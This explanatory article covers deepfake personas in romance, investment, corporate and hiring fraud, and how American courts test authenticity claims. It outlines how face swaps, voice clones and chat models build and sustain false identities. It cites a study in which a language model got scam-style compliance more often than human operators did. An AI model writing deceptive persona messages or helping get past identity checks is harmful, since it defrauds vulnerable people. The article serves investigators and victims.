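# Deepfake personas in online deception, and how investigators and courts test claims that an identity is synthetic

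## What a synthetic persona is, and the questions an investigator or court must answer

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has generated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it passes for a genuine record of a person or event. A synthetic persona is an online identity presented through deepfakes, which may be a profile picture, a voice on the telephone or a face on a video call that others take for a real person's. A persona may copy a living person or depict someone who doesn't exist. The operator is the person or group that runs the persona. The word "deepfake" began as the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic clips with celebrities' faces mapped onto the performers' bodies. People now apply it to almost any AI-made fake, including cloned voices.

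An early fraud shows what there is to find out. In 2019 the head of a British subsidiary of a German energy company took a call from a man he believed to be the parent company's chief executive. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier, and he sent nearly £200,000. The voice was a deepfake, according to Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, a survey by a computer science researcher who is also a lawyer and a retired federal judge. Anyone investigating such a call has three questions to answer:

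1. Did someone generate or alter the recording, image or voice?
2. Does the person shown or heard exist?
3. Who operated the persona?

In the energy company's case, a program generated the voice, imitating a real chief executive who had not made the call. These facts do not establish who the caller was.

The answers are independent of one another, and much confusion comes from treating one as if it settled the rest. A real person who is entitled to speak can use a generated face. *From AI avatars to virtual reality crime scenes*, from AM 590 The Answer, describes a New York man without a lawyer who tried to argue his case by video through an AI-generated avatar. The judges saw within seconds that the speaker was not real, but the litigant and his lawsuit were. Arizona's Supreme Court itself announces all its decisions in videos with AI-generated presenters. Chief Justice Ann Timmer described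 them to Phoenix New Times as "our voice in better-looking people," and they read scripts prepared at the court.

A false identity can be built without AI. Suppose a swindler downloads a surgeon's holiday videos and sends them to a stranger under another name. A forensic examiner who tests the files will correctly find that they are genuine camera recordings, and the man in them exists, but the identity is still false. Genuine files therefore do not prove that a persona is genuine, just as a finding of AI generation does not by itself prove fraud. Files can also be altered without AI. Grossman and Grimm use the term "cheap fakes" for media that people alter by hand with ordinary editing tools, such as a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi with her speech slurred to make her seem drunk or demented.

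Different questions also tend to require evidence from different sources. In December 2023 a recording spread online in which a high school principal in Maryland appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal denied it was his voice. Forensic experts found traces of AI generation in the recording, which supported his denial but did not show who made it. The email that had spread the recording linked it to the school's athletic director, whose contract the school was not renewing. Investigators traced the email to a server connected to him.

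### How the media are made and combined

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, sorted definitions from academic papers by how the fake relates to a real person. One identity may replace another, as when software puts one person's face over someone else's. A real person may keep their identity while the maker changes an attribute such as age or expression. Or the maker may invent a person outright. Of 659 papers with a usable definition, about 95% dealt with replacement, 9% with changed attributes and only 6% with wholly invented people (a paper could count under more than one heading). A language model did the sorting, and the researchers corrected it by hand where its reasoning and its answer disagreed, so the smaller figures are approximate. The imbalance matters here because an investigator looking into a wholly invented persona has no original person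 to contact.

Generated portraits supply the faces of these invented people. One method, the generative adversarial network of 2014, trains two programs in competition. A generator produces images, a discriminator classifies images as real photographs or generated ones, and the generator improves with each round of feedback. Diffusion models, which came into use later, start from visual noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

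A face swap alters footage of a real person. In the classic design, a program called an encoder is trained on many pictures of two people, A and B, and learns to compress their faces to the features they share. Two other programs, called decoders, learn to rebuild the faces from the compressed versions, one for A and one for B. The maker then feeds A's compressed face into B's decoder. Because that decoder has learned to rebuild only B, it produces B's face with A's expression and head angle. (Grossman and Grimm describe the same steps but reverse the two people in the last one.) Newer designs need far less material, and Liu and colleagues list one from 2021 that works from a single example.

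Voice-cloning software extracts the distinctive features of a person's voice from samples of their speech. It then either reads typed text in that voice or converts another speaker's words into it. Separate lip-synchronising programs match the mouth in a video to the new soundtrack. A chat model, which is a language model that replies to messages, can write the persona's messages. It can keep a biography consistent over weeks of correspondence and write in languages the operator does not speak.

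An operator picks from these to suit the channel, using a portrait for the profile, a chat model for messages, a voice clone for phone calls, and a face swap if the other person insists on video. A person may write some of the messages and software the rest. Because one persona can combine genuine, altered and invented parts, a finding about the profile photograph does not establish whether the voice is genuine.

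A synthetic persona is different from what banks call a "synthetic identity," which a fraudster assembles from real and invented personal data, such as a child's genuine Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth, to open accounts and borrow money. A synthetic identity doesn't need a face or voice, and may not involve AI. The two overlap when a bank checks new customers by video and the fraudster generates a face to go with the made-up name. Even then, the proof differs, because credit files and government records expose the false data, while a test of the recording is evidence only about the face.

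### The minimum of evidence law

When a dispute about a persona reaches court, the judge decides what evidence the jury may see. The party that offers an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party that objects is the opponent. American federal courts apply the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (published officially by U.S. Courts), which Congress enacted in 1975. Many states have modelled their own rules on them.

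Rule 901(a) governs authentication, which means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is. The bar is low, since the proponent needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" to that effect, and the testimony of a witness with knowledge will usually do. Whether an item is authentic therefore depends on what the proponent claims it is. If the British executive had recorded his call, the file would have been authentic as "the call I received", even though the voice was cloned, but not as "our chief executive ordering a payment". Victims of deepfake fraud will often hold genuine records of their dealings with a false persona.

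Rule 104 divides the work between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides preliminary questions about whether evidence is admissible. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the standard for those decisions is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some further fact is true. For that evidence, the Court held in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that fact by a preponderance. Authentication ordinarily follows this lighter sufficiency standard.

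Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan and offers as evidence a voice message in which the borrower allegedly admits the debt. The borrower says the message is a voice clone. The lender testifies that they have known the borrower for ten years and recognise the voice. The borrower produces telephone records suggesting that the message came from someone else's number, and an expert who heard signs that the voice was generated. The judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the message is genuine, though judges seldom put numbers on such things. Under the sufficiency standard, the judge admits the message because a reasonable jury could believe the lender. Under the preponderance standard, the judge excludes it because they must first be persuaded that it is more likely genuine than not. If a message is admitted under either standard, the jury can still conclude that it is fake.

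The gap matters more for deepfakes than for forged letters, because a good voice clone fools the very witness Rule 901 relies on. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules concedes this in a draft Rule 901(c), which would apply the preponderance standard once the opponent has produced real evidence of fabrication. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, also notes that some courts have confused the two standards, applying the lighter one to requirements that belong under Rule 104(a). In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to propose adding the preponderance standard to the text of Rule 104(a), "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901(a) does provide otherwise, so that amendment alone would not raise the standard for admitting a disputed recording.

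Under Rule 403, the judge may also exclude relevant, authentic evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A realistic video of something that never happened is an obvious candidate for exclusion, even if no one lied about how it was made.

### Acknowledged and disguised AI material

Grossman and Grimm distinguish acknowledged from unacknowledged AI-generated evidence. When evidence is acknowledged, nobody disputes that an AI system produced it. When it is unacknowledged, one side says the item shows what actually happened and the other says it is a deepfake. An unacknowledged item may be genuine, so "disguised" is accurate only if the accusation turns out to be right. The advisory committee makes much the same distinction. Its concern with acknowledged output, such as a program's comparison of two works of art,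 is reliability, as it would be with an expert witness, while its concern with a suspected deepfake is authenticity.

The Arizona Court of Appeals held in *State v. Horcasitas* on September 30, 2026, that openly acknowledging AI material does not make it harmless. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and an AI-generated video of him played last. The video opened by disclosing that it showed "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, 2025). The figure thanked the speakers, then addressed Horcasitas and said that it believed in forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words and told Gault (*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026) that she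 had meant to sway the judge.

Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI," and added that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang imposed ten and a half, the longest sentence he could give. The defence lawyer told KVIA that nobody had warned his side that the statement would use AI. But the defence had not objected at the hearing, so on appeal Horcasitas had to show fundamental error, a harder test than he would have faced if his lawyer had objected.

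The State and the victim's family replied that the video openly credited the sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The State also called the video reliable because it reflected what a sister close to Pelkey believed he would have said and matched a statement he had written. The three judges disagreed. Arizona's Supreme Court had earlier considered, in *State v. Rose*, photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which came close to the limit of what a sentencing judge should see. Those photographs captured a real moment, whereas the panel wrote that the Pelkey video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026).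 The panel also wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error", because the figure had called itself "a true representation" of the dead man.

The court upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. It objected to the video presenting the sister's words as her brother's, but not to the genuine footage of Pelkey, a point Brown (2026) also makes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. Wales says she is ready to read the same script in her own voice next time.

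All three questions had clear answers in this case. The video was AI-made, Pelkey had existed, and everyone knew who was behind the figure. The judge went wrong by responding to the sister's belief as though it were the dead man's testimony. The panel's reasoning on prejudice is less secure. A plea for forgiveness would normally shorten a sentence, yet Lang imposed a longer one than the prosecution requested, and the panel admitted that the record does not show precisely how the video affected the sentence. The apparent forgiveness may have lengthened it by making Pelkey seem a better man and his death a greater loss, since Lang said it reflected the character that others had described that day. The ruling concerns fairness and reliability at a sentencing before a judge, and it leaves open what a court should do with a disputed recording that one party swears is real.

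### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people caught on genuine recordings. Once the public knows that video and audio can be faked, these people can escape blame by calling the recordings deepfakes. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this effect the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security* (2019). They argued that the effect grows as people learn more about deepfakes, so warning the public makes false denials easier to believe.

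The advisory committee uses the phrase more broadly, for the risk that jurors come to think no evidence can be trusted, and it relies on Rule 403 to address that risk. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case. Judges can exclude that sort of general doubt fairly easily, but a specific denial is harder to deal with because honest and dishonest people make it in the same words. The Maryland principal said that the voice on the recording was not his, and it took months to establish that he was telling the truth.

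## Romance and investment fraud with generated suitors and celebrities

The U.S. Department of Justice defines romance fraud as a confidence scheme in which someone feigns romantic interest in a victim and later takes money or property under false pretences. Online scammers have often used a stranger's photographs for this. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) follows a man whose photographs scammers have put into hundreds of false profiles over more than eight years. A scammer who relies on stolen photographs has to keep finding excuses when the victim eventually asks for a video call, whereas one with a face swap can take the call.

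### The false crown prince of Dubai

A Filipino domestic worker, whom the news agency AFP called Maria, lost a year's savings to a man posing as the crown prince of Dubai. AFP reported her story in July 2026, and the full text appears in Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026).

Maria met someone on a dating site who was posing as Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed. The real prince has more than 17 million Instagram followers and writes poetry under the pen name Fazza. Impersonators have many genuine pictures of him to use, and some also copy his poems. If Maria had looked the prince up, she would have found a real man whose face and poems matched, but she still would not have known who was writing to her.

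The conversation moved to a messaging app, where the man wrote to her constantly, even while she slept. They then spoke on live video calls. AFP watched a recording of one WhatsApp call. The picture flickered and the voice was not the prince's, but the face looked like his and the lip movements matched the words.

That combination fits a face swap, which keeps the operator's mouth movements, so the lips match what he says in his own voice. AFP could not establish which tools he used. The greeting it quotes ("Hello beloved") would suit any victim, so it does not by itself rule out a clip prepared beforehand and played into the call. Maria could have noticed that the voice was wrong only if she knew how the prince sounds, and flicker is easy to blame on a poor connection.

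He then asked for 100,000 pesos, about $1,625, for a marriage certificate and a "royal membership card" that he said would help her get a job in Dubai, and she paid. AFP does not mention any checks she made before paying, and describes her as too lovelorn at first to suspect anything. If she took the calls as proof of his identity, she was relying on a test that worked reasonably well before face swaps let a swindler with stolen photographs appear on a live call as the person in them.

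Maria became suspicious when he proposed meeting at a hotel and wanted another 60,000 pesos for the booking. She looked closely at his Facebook page and saw that the account was based in Nigeria. She told him to go to hell and cut off contact. The account's location contradicted his story but did not identify him. She might have checked it before paying, and doing so required no analysis of his face. Researchers have traced some of the "fake Dubai prince" frauds to Nigerian crime syndicates, but AFP reported no arrest in Maria's case.

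### Bon Jovi, Brad Pitt and the Hong Kong ring

Leslie Pickett, a 55-year-old woman from Louisiana, had idolised the singer Jon Bon Jovi since she was 14. An unverified Instagram account with his photograph messaged her, and the conversation continued on WhatsApp and Telegram. According to IBTimes UK's *Fake Jon Bon Jovi Used AI Videos to Scam Woman* (2026), the operator spent seven months building trust before he asked for money. He sent her videos, made within minutes of her instructions, in which the singer appeared to carry them out.

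Such a video would once have been good evidence, because a swindler with only old concert footage cannot make the singer do something new on request. With a video generator he can, and a quick response then shows only that he has the software ready. Pickett also had a video call with the false Bon Jovi. PCWPlus' *Ez a nő 1 évig azt hitte, Jon Bon Jovival randizik*, a Hungarian summary of her interview with Business Insider, reports that the call lasted a few seconds and the picture was poor, but that she said it looked like him. A call that short gave her little time to notice faults.

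The operator asked for fees for a meeting and a security check, which Pickett paid through PayPal, Cash App and bitcoin. When the promised meetings kept falling through, she shared her doubts with the journalist Mariana van Zeller, who was making a documentary about romance fraud. Van Zeller and an ethical hacker used a fake bitcoin transaction to obtain the operator's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and traced it to Lagos. By then Pickett had so much debt that she risked losing her home.

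The false Brad Pitt who deceived a French woman, called Anne in the press, used mainly still pictures. Someone claiming to be the actor's mother contacted her on Facebook in 2023, and "Pitt" began writing afterwards, according to iHeart's *Fraudster Pretending To Be Brad Pitt Scams Woman Out Of $850K* (2025). He sent AI-generated images of himself, proposed marriage, and said that he needed money for cancer treatment. Anne divorced her husband, a millionaire. By her own account, she searched the internet for the pictures, found no copies, and concluded that he had taken them just for her. An image search can expose a stolen photograph by finding the original online, but a newly generated picture has no original, so a victim may take the empty result as evidence that the picture is real.

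The ring that Hong Kong police broke up in 2024 combined romance with investment fraud. In this variant, the suitor can get money without pleading for it. They mention that they have done well in cryptocurrency and introduce the victim to a trading site that the gang controls, which displays invented profits. Al Levine told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that he withdrew his investments because of a woman called Daisy and a fake trading site. His daughter warned him that the money would be gone the moment he sent it. He then borrowed another $20,000 because Daisy had told him he could increase his profits.

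Hong Kong police said a fraud ring first contacted men with a text message that seemed to have been sent to the wrong number. Its members used generated portraits to pose as attractive women, and face swaps when the men asked for video calls. Police arrested 27 people, some of them recent digital media graduates, and found a training manual that taught recruits how to exploit a victim's feelings.

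| Persona | Media | Duration | Reported loss | Legal outcome reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown prince of Dubai | Messages, live video calls | Not given | 100,000 pesos ($1,625) | None | Geo News |
| Jon Bon Jovi | Videos made on request, one very short call | About ten months | More than $10,000 | None; IP address in Lagos | IBTimes UK and PCWPlus |
| Brad Pitt | Messages, generated images | Began in 2023 | €830,000 | French investigation opened in 2025 | Geo News and iHeart |
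| Invented women (Hong Kong ring) | Generated portraits, face swaps on calls | About a year | HK$360 million (US$46 million), all victims together | 27 arrests | Hong Kong police |

### What the Ghana pleas establish about AI

A recent American case shows how hard it can be to tell what part AI played in a fraud, even after the defendants have pleaded guilty. Jamal and Kamal Abubakari, 22-year-old twin brothers from Ghana, and Amanda Joy Opoku-Boachie, 53, of Hawaii, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. From about July 2024 to April 2026, they and others courted mostly older Americans on dating sites and social media. The victims wired more than $9 million to accounts the conspirators controlled, according to Maui Now's *Maui woman pleads guilty to conspiracy involving international romance fraud scheme* (2026). All three defendants agreed to forfeit watches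 and jewellery. They face up to 20 years in prison and are due to be sentenced on February 9 and 10, 2027.

*Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026), a USA Today story carried by Money Talks News, reported that the three defendants had admitted a scheme "using AI-driven video". In the government's account of the pleas, as Maui Now relays it, prosecutors described "fake personas" and false stories but did not mention AI. Nor did they mention it when they announced the charges in May, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ghanaian Nationals Indicted for Romance Fraud Scams*.

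The AI allegation concerns a different defendant, Frederick Kumi, a Ghanaian socialite who goes by Abu Trica. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ghanaian National Charged with Running Romance Scams That Took Over $8 Million* alleged that the people behind his scheme used AI software "to assume false identities". After Ghana extradited him in July 2026, the department's *Ghanaian National Extradited to U.S. to Face Accusations* alleged that Kumi himself used "AI-driven video platforms" and appeared to victims as invented women. He has not been convicted.

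In a statement of June 4, 2026, quoted in GhanaWeb's *US Department of Justice shares major update on Abu Trica's case* (2026), the department summarised three indictments together and wrote that "the defendants" had used AI-driven video. It also gave one period for all of them, July 2024 to April 2026. Those are the dates in the twins' case, whereas Kumi's indictment covers April 2023 to November 2025. The department evidently merged details from separate cases, and it may have extended the AI allegation from Kumi to the twins in the same way.

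The twins may still have used AI video. USA Today attributed the claim to court documents, and a plea agreement can contain admissions that a press release leaves out. But the pleas as announced establish only a fraud with false personas, not how the defendants made them. The department also has not explained the term "AI-driven video platform", which could mean a live face swap or a service that produces clips of an invented presenter.

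The June statement reported losses of more than $15 million and over 130 American victims. According to EconoTimes' *Three Defendants Plead Guilty in Romance Fraud Case* (2026), the department has not explained how those totals relate to the $9 million in the pleas.

### Why prosecutors seldom have to prove that AI was used

To prove wire fraud under section 1343 of Title 18 of the United States Code, prosecutors must show a scheme to obtain money or property by false statements or promises, an intent to defraud, and the use of an interstate or international electronic communication to carry out the scheme. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the person deciding whether to pay. For conspiracy, the charge in the Ghana case, prosecutors need only show that the defendants knowingly agreed to commit such a fraud. They do not have to prove how a swindler made the lie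 convincing.

Suppose two men each tell a widow that they are oil engineers stranded abroad who need $20,000 for a flight home. One sends her photographs of a stranger, and the other appears on video with a generated face. Prosecutors can prove both frauds with her testimony, the messages, the bank transfer and evidence of who controlled the receiving account. In the second case they could also call an examiner to show that the face was generated, but the charge doesn't require this, and it would give the defence an expert to attack. Often there would be no video to examine because nobody recorded the call.

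The same charges therefore cover romance frauds with and without AI. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Van Yeboah, another Ghanaian defendant, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to pay back $10,149,429.17. The department also reported that Daniel Inweregbu, a Nigerian, pleaded guilty in 2025 for his part in a romance scam, to a conspiracy that included using an assumed name in a mail fraud. Even that offence depends only on the false name and would apply to a swindler who wrote by hand. *The Abu Trica case* (Shaban, 2025) identifies the prosecution of Kumi as the first American romance-fraud case against a Ghanaian in which prosecutors cited AI, but the charges were the usual wire-fraud conspiracy and money-laundering conspiracy.

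Some offences depend on the kind of persona the operator chose. Aggravated identity theft requires the use of a real person's identifying details, so it might cover someone posing as Bon Jovi but could not cover someone posing as a woman who never existed. A few newer laws make fabrication part of the crime, which ordinary fraud law does not. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it an offence to publish certain sexual deepfakes of an identifiable person without consent.

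This leaves a poor public record of AI fraud. Very few convictions include proof that AI was used, because prosecutors rarely need to prove it. Press releases that mention AI include allegations that no court has tested, and a researcher who counts them may attach the allegations to the wrong defendants, as could easily happen with the twins. A guilty plea makes the record worse because it ends the case before a trial where witnesses might have described the software. The method can still come up at sentencing, where a judge may treat an elaborate deception as a reason for a longer term.

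### The official loss figures

The FBI received nearly 18,000 complaints of romance fraud in 2024, with losses of about $672 million, according to Fortune (2025). People over 60 made about 7,600 of those complaints (about 42%) and lost $389 million (about 58%). The figures do not separate cases involving generated suitors from those involving stolen photographs.

For 2025, the FBI separately counted about 22,000 complaints related to AI across all kinds of internet crime. Losses in those complaints came to about $893 million, roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total reported losses. This is the closest thing to an official measure of AI-assisted fraud, but it depends on what victims know and choose to report. The true share could be higher, because victims who never suspected that a face was generated will not mention AI, or lower, because others may blame AI for a video that was stolen.

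Other totals are larger but even less useful for measuring AI's role. The Associated Press put American losses to romance scams in 2025 at $1.3 billion. This does not show that losses doubled in a year, because the FBI's figure for 2024 covers only complaints made to the FBI. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Americans had lost $2.1 billion in a year to scams that began on social media, many of which did not involve romance. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nongovernmental group, estimates that consumers worldwide lost $442 billion to scams of every kind in 2025.

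One in seven American adults has lost money to romance scams, according to an estimate from van Zeller's documentary reported in TechRadar's *She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house*. That would be more than 35 million people. The FBI receives only about 18,000 complaints in a year, so either almost nobody complains or the estimate counts a much wider range of deceptions. Shame keeps some victims quiet, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

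### How much AI adds to the deception

Some of the largest losses involved little or no synthetic media. Linderman (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway*, that Jean Booth, a woman from Ohio, lost $90,000 to a boyfriend called Donnie whom she never met or spoke to by phone. They exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days, about 44 a day. By the end, part of her knew that he would not turn up. More convincing images could hardly have increased the deception, and a deepfake detector would not have helped her much.

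A woman called Gaby lost close to $1 million over two years to a man who approached her on LinkedIn. *Woman loses nearly $1M in LinkedIn romance scam* (Knutsson, 2026) describes how he returned her first payment before asking for more. This old confidence trick costs the swindler little and makes him appear to be someone who pays his debts. In Nebraska, a 73-year-old woman spent nine months buying gift cards for a man she believed was the country singer Randy Owen, and sent him photographs of the cards. She lost $39,000, according to KLIN, and the sheriff's office did not describe any use of AI.

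Those cases show that fraud can succeed without AI, but not that AI makes no difference. Comparing losses does not settle the question, because the size of a loss depends heavily on what the victim has or can borrow. Maria, who saw a moving face on a live call, lost $1,625, which was everything she had saved in a year. Booth saw only messages and lost more than 50 times as much. Reporters are also more likely to write about a fake Bon Jovi than about another scammer posing as a widower with stolen photographs, so the published cases do not show how common either kind is.

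A better measure would be how many of the people an operator contacts go on to pay. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, reports an experiment that comes closer to this. Participants exchanged messages for a week with human operators and a language model, without knowing which was which. They trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans. The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations, and estimated that 87% of the labour consists of structured conversation that software could take over.

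These results suggest that AI makes the fraud more effective, but complying with a request in a week-long study is very different from sending a stranger one's savings. The experiment also tested only written conversation, not generated faces or voices. The model presumably succeeded by answering promptly, remembering details and seeming to care, as good swindlers already do. On this evidence, AI seems to carry out the old methods with less human labour. Booth's 44 messages a day would be heavy work for someone courting several people at once, but a chat model could produce them with almost no human effort.

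Generated faces probably matter most when a victim asks for proof. Pickett's instructions, Anne's image search and the video calls in Hong Kong all tested the persona, and in each case synthetic media helped it pass. Weeks or months of attention had built most of the trust that made the victims willing to pay. The Hong Kong ring had face-swapping software for the calls and a manual on emotional manipulation for everything else.

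A victim can check where an account is based, who receives the money, and whether the real person's office has heard of the meeting. David Rand, a Cornell University researcher, told AFP that once live video deepfakes improve, it will be "fundamentally impossible" to tell whether any remote conversation is real. That may prove true of the video, but it overlooks these other checks. AARP's *Romance Scammer Poses as Keanu Reeves Using AI* describes a woman who spent three years in a relationship with a false Keanu Reeves, lost thousands of dollars, and unwittingly became a money mule, someone who passes on stolen funds for a criminal. Those transfers had to go to a real account, however convincing the impersonation was.

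## False colleagues, job applicants and commentators, and how to check a live caller

Posing as a colleague is easier than courting a stranger, because the victim already trusts the person being impersonated and may be used to taking orders from them.

### The Arup transfers

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The sender wanted to discuss confidential transactions and invited him to a group video conference. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

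The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that four to six staff were at the meeting. The supposed finance chief spent most of it giving instructions about investments and ended it in a hurry. More instructions followed by instant message. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Police told the South China Morning Post that everyone else on the calls had been a fake representation of a real person. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the swindlers had used fake voices and images, and said that they had not compromised its internal systems.

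The police described deepfakes made in advance, rather than several accomplices wearing face swaps on a live call. In February 2024 Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the swindlers had made them from video and audio of their targets found on YouTube, and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The security secretary gave legislators the same account that June in a written reply, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*. He did not name Arup, but the sum and the date match.

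Neither man explained how investigators reached this conclusion, though it fits the employee's memory of a boss who gave orders and left. The Standard also reported that the swindlers held one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff, but it is unclear from the police account of the group meeting how they managed those.

If the meeting was a recording, one unexpected question would probably have exposed it. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan thought employees don't ask such questions because subordinates generally do not interrupt their supervisors, and a boss who claims to be swamped leaves no time for questions. The method worked again in May 2024, when an employee of a multinational trading company spent nearly 30 minutes on video with a "fake boss" and sent almost HK$4 million. Police believe the scammer had altered public footage and played it into the call.

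### Real footage in a false meeting

A false colleague need not be synthetic. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (November 2026) described an operation called FaceStealer, which had taken more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months.

The hackers take over the Telegram or other messaging account of someone whose computer they have already broken into. They read the old conversations and write to a contact to suggest a video call. The link leads to a copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams on the hackers' own server, where the contact sees a genuine webcam recording of the earlier victim. The hackers made it secretly while that victim waited for a previous false call to begin. A chat message in the earlier victim's name then says that the others cannot hear the contact, and offers a fix that installs malware. During the call, the hackers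 also record the contact's face to use on the next victim.

The fake sound fault also explains why nobody on the screen reacts to what the contact says. As in the Arup meeting, the scammers avoided a spoken conversation, which their recordings could not have sustained.

According to the FBI's technical alert on North Korean cryptocurrency thefts, the hackers have begun to generate deepfake videos, but their scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on stolen genuine footage. The headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) is less precise, attributing the thefts to "deepfake video calls", and the article quotes the Justice Department on deepfakes of influential people in the industry.

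### How North Korean workers get hired

North Korea also places people inside companies for months or years. Thousands of state-controlled technicians take remote jobs abroad under false identities, and the government receives an estimated 85–90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Most of what American prosecutors have proved about these workers involves stolen names and borrowed addresses.

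Companies hired a man they knew as "Andrew M." and sent his laptops to Matthew Knoot's homes in Nashville, Tennessee. Knoot installed remote-access software on them, which a North Korean in China used to do the work. Andrew M. was a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. The companies paid more than $250,000 for the work, and most or all of it went into US tax records as the real man's income. A judge sentenced Knoot to 18 months in prison in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

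Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, of New Jersey, took part in a much larger version. Their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The two men set up shell companies to make the workers seem affiliated with legitimate American businesses, and Kejia Wang supervised hosts who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced in April 2026 that Kejia Wang had received 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang 92. Fortune (2025) reported that Christina Chapman, sentenced in 2025, had labelled each laptop in her house with the company it came from and the stolen identity it went with.

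The department did not mention face swaps when it announced the Knoot and Wang sentences. A false applicant does not always need to steal a name, either. In October 2026 prosecutors in Ohio charged 14 people over jobs at more than 70 companies. They allege that one defendant, Michael Bostelle of Pennsylvania, supplied his own name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a remote worker get hired (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

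CyberScoop reported that Microsoft found the workers using an AI app called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, sometimes using the same generated picture for several personas. An employer checking the call for deepfakes could easily miss this, because the worker has altered the document to match his face and can appear on camera undisguised. His face will match the document, and software that checks for a live face swap will correctly find none. Microsoft (2026) describes this kind of identity fabrication as one way AI lets the groups sustain their work on a large scale at low cost.

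The evidence for live face swaps comes mostly from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the threat but also see attempts that never reach court. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reports that the swaps let one operator interview for the same job several times as different people. According to Biometric Update, the security company ESET has found workers swapping in the face of the person they are impersonating during live video. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* describes footage of two applicants who had stolen the identities of Mexican engineers called Mateo and Alfredo, and whose AI face filters visibly failed during the interviews. Such recordings prove that applicants have tried the method, but we can't tell from them how often it works, since an interviewer who is fooled has no reason to publish the video.

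By October 2026 the FBI was warning that the workers were paying Americans to appear on camera in interviews and meetings, a method that needs no AI. They were also hiring freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do some of the work. The bureau attributes the growing use of paid helpers partly to better detection by companies. The face and voice in these interviews are real, but they belong to someone who will not do the job.

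### Oliver Taylor, a columnist nobody could find

Opinion editors also deal with strangers remotely, often with fewer checks than employers make. Oliver Taylor claimed to be a University of Birmingham student who wrote about Jewish affairs, and the Jerusalem Post and the Times of Israel published his work. In the Algemeiner, an American Jewish newspaper, he accused the London academic Mazen Masri and his wife, the Palestinian rights campaigner Ryvka Barnard, of being "known terrorist sympathizers". They denied it. Masri, who had helped launch an Israeli lawsuit against the spyware company NSO, felt that something was wrong with the face in Taylor's photograph and alerted Reuters.

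Raphael Satter published Reuters's findings in July 2020, in *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier*. The university had no record of Taylor. The British telephone number he had given editors produced an error message, and he did not answer the agency's emails. Apart from his articles, he had left almost no trace online. Six experts thought his portrait had the characteristics of a deepfake, and one pointed to distortions in the background and glitches around the neck and collar.

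The university's answer was stronger evidence than the portrait because it contradicted a specific claim in Taylor's biography. When the Times of Israel took down his work, he wrote to protest but could not prove who he was. Reuters never learned who had invented him.

### Checks that ignore the picture

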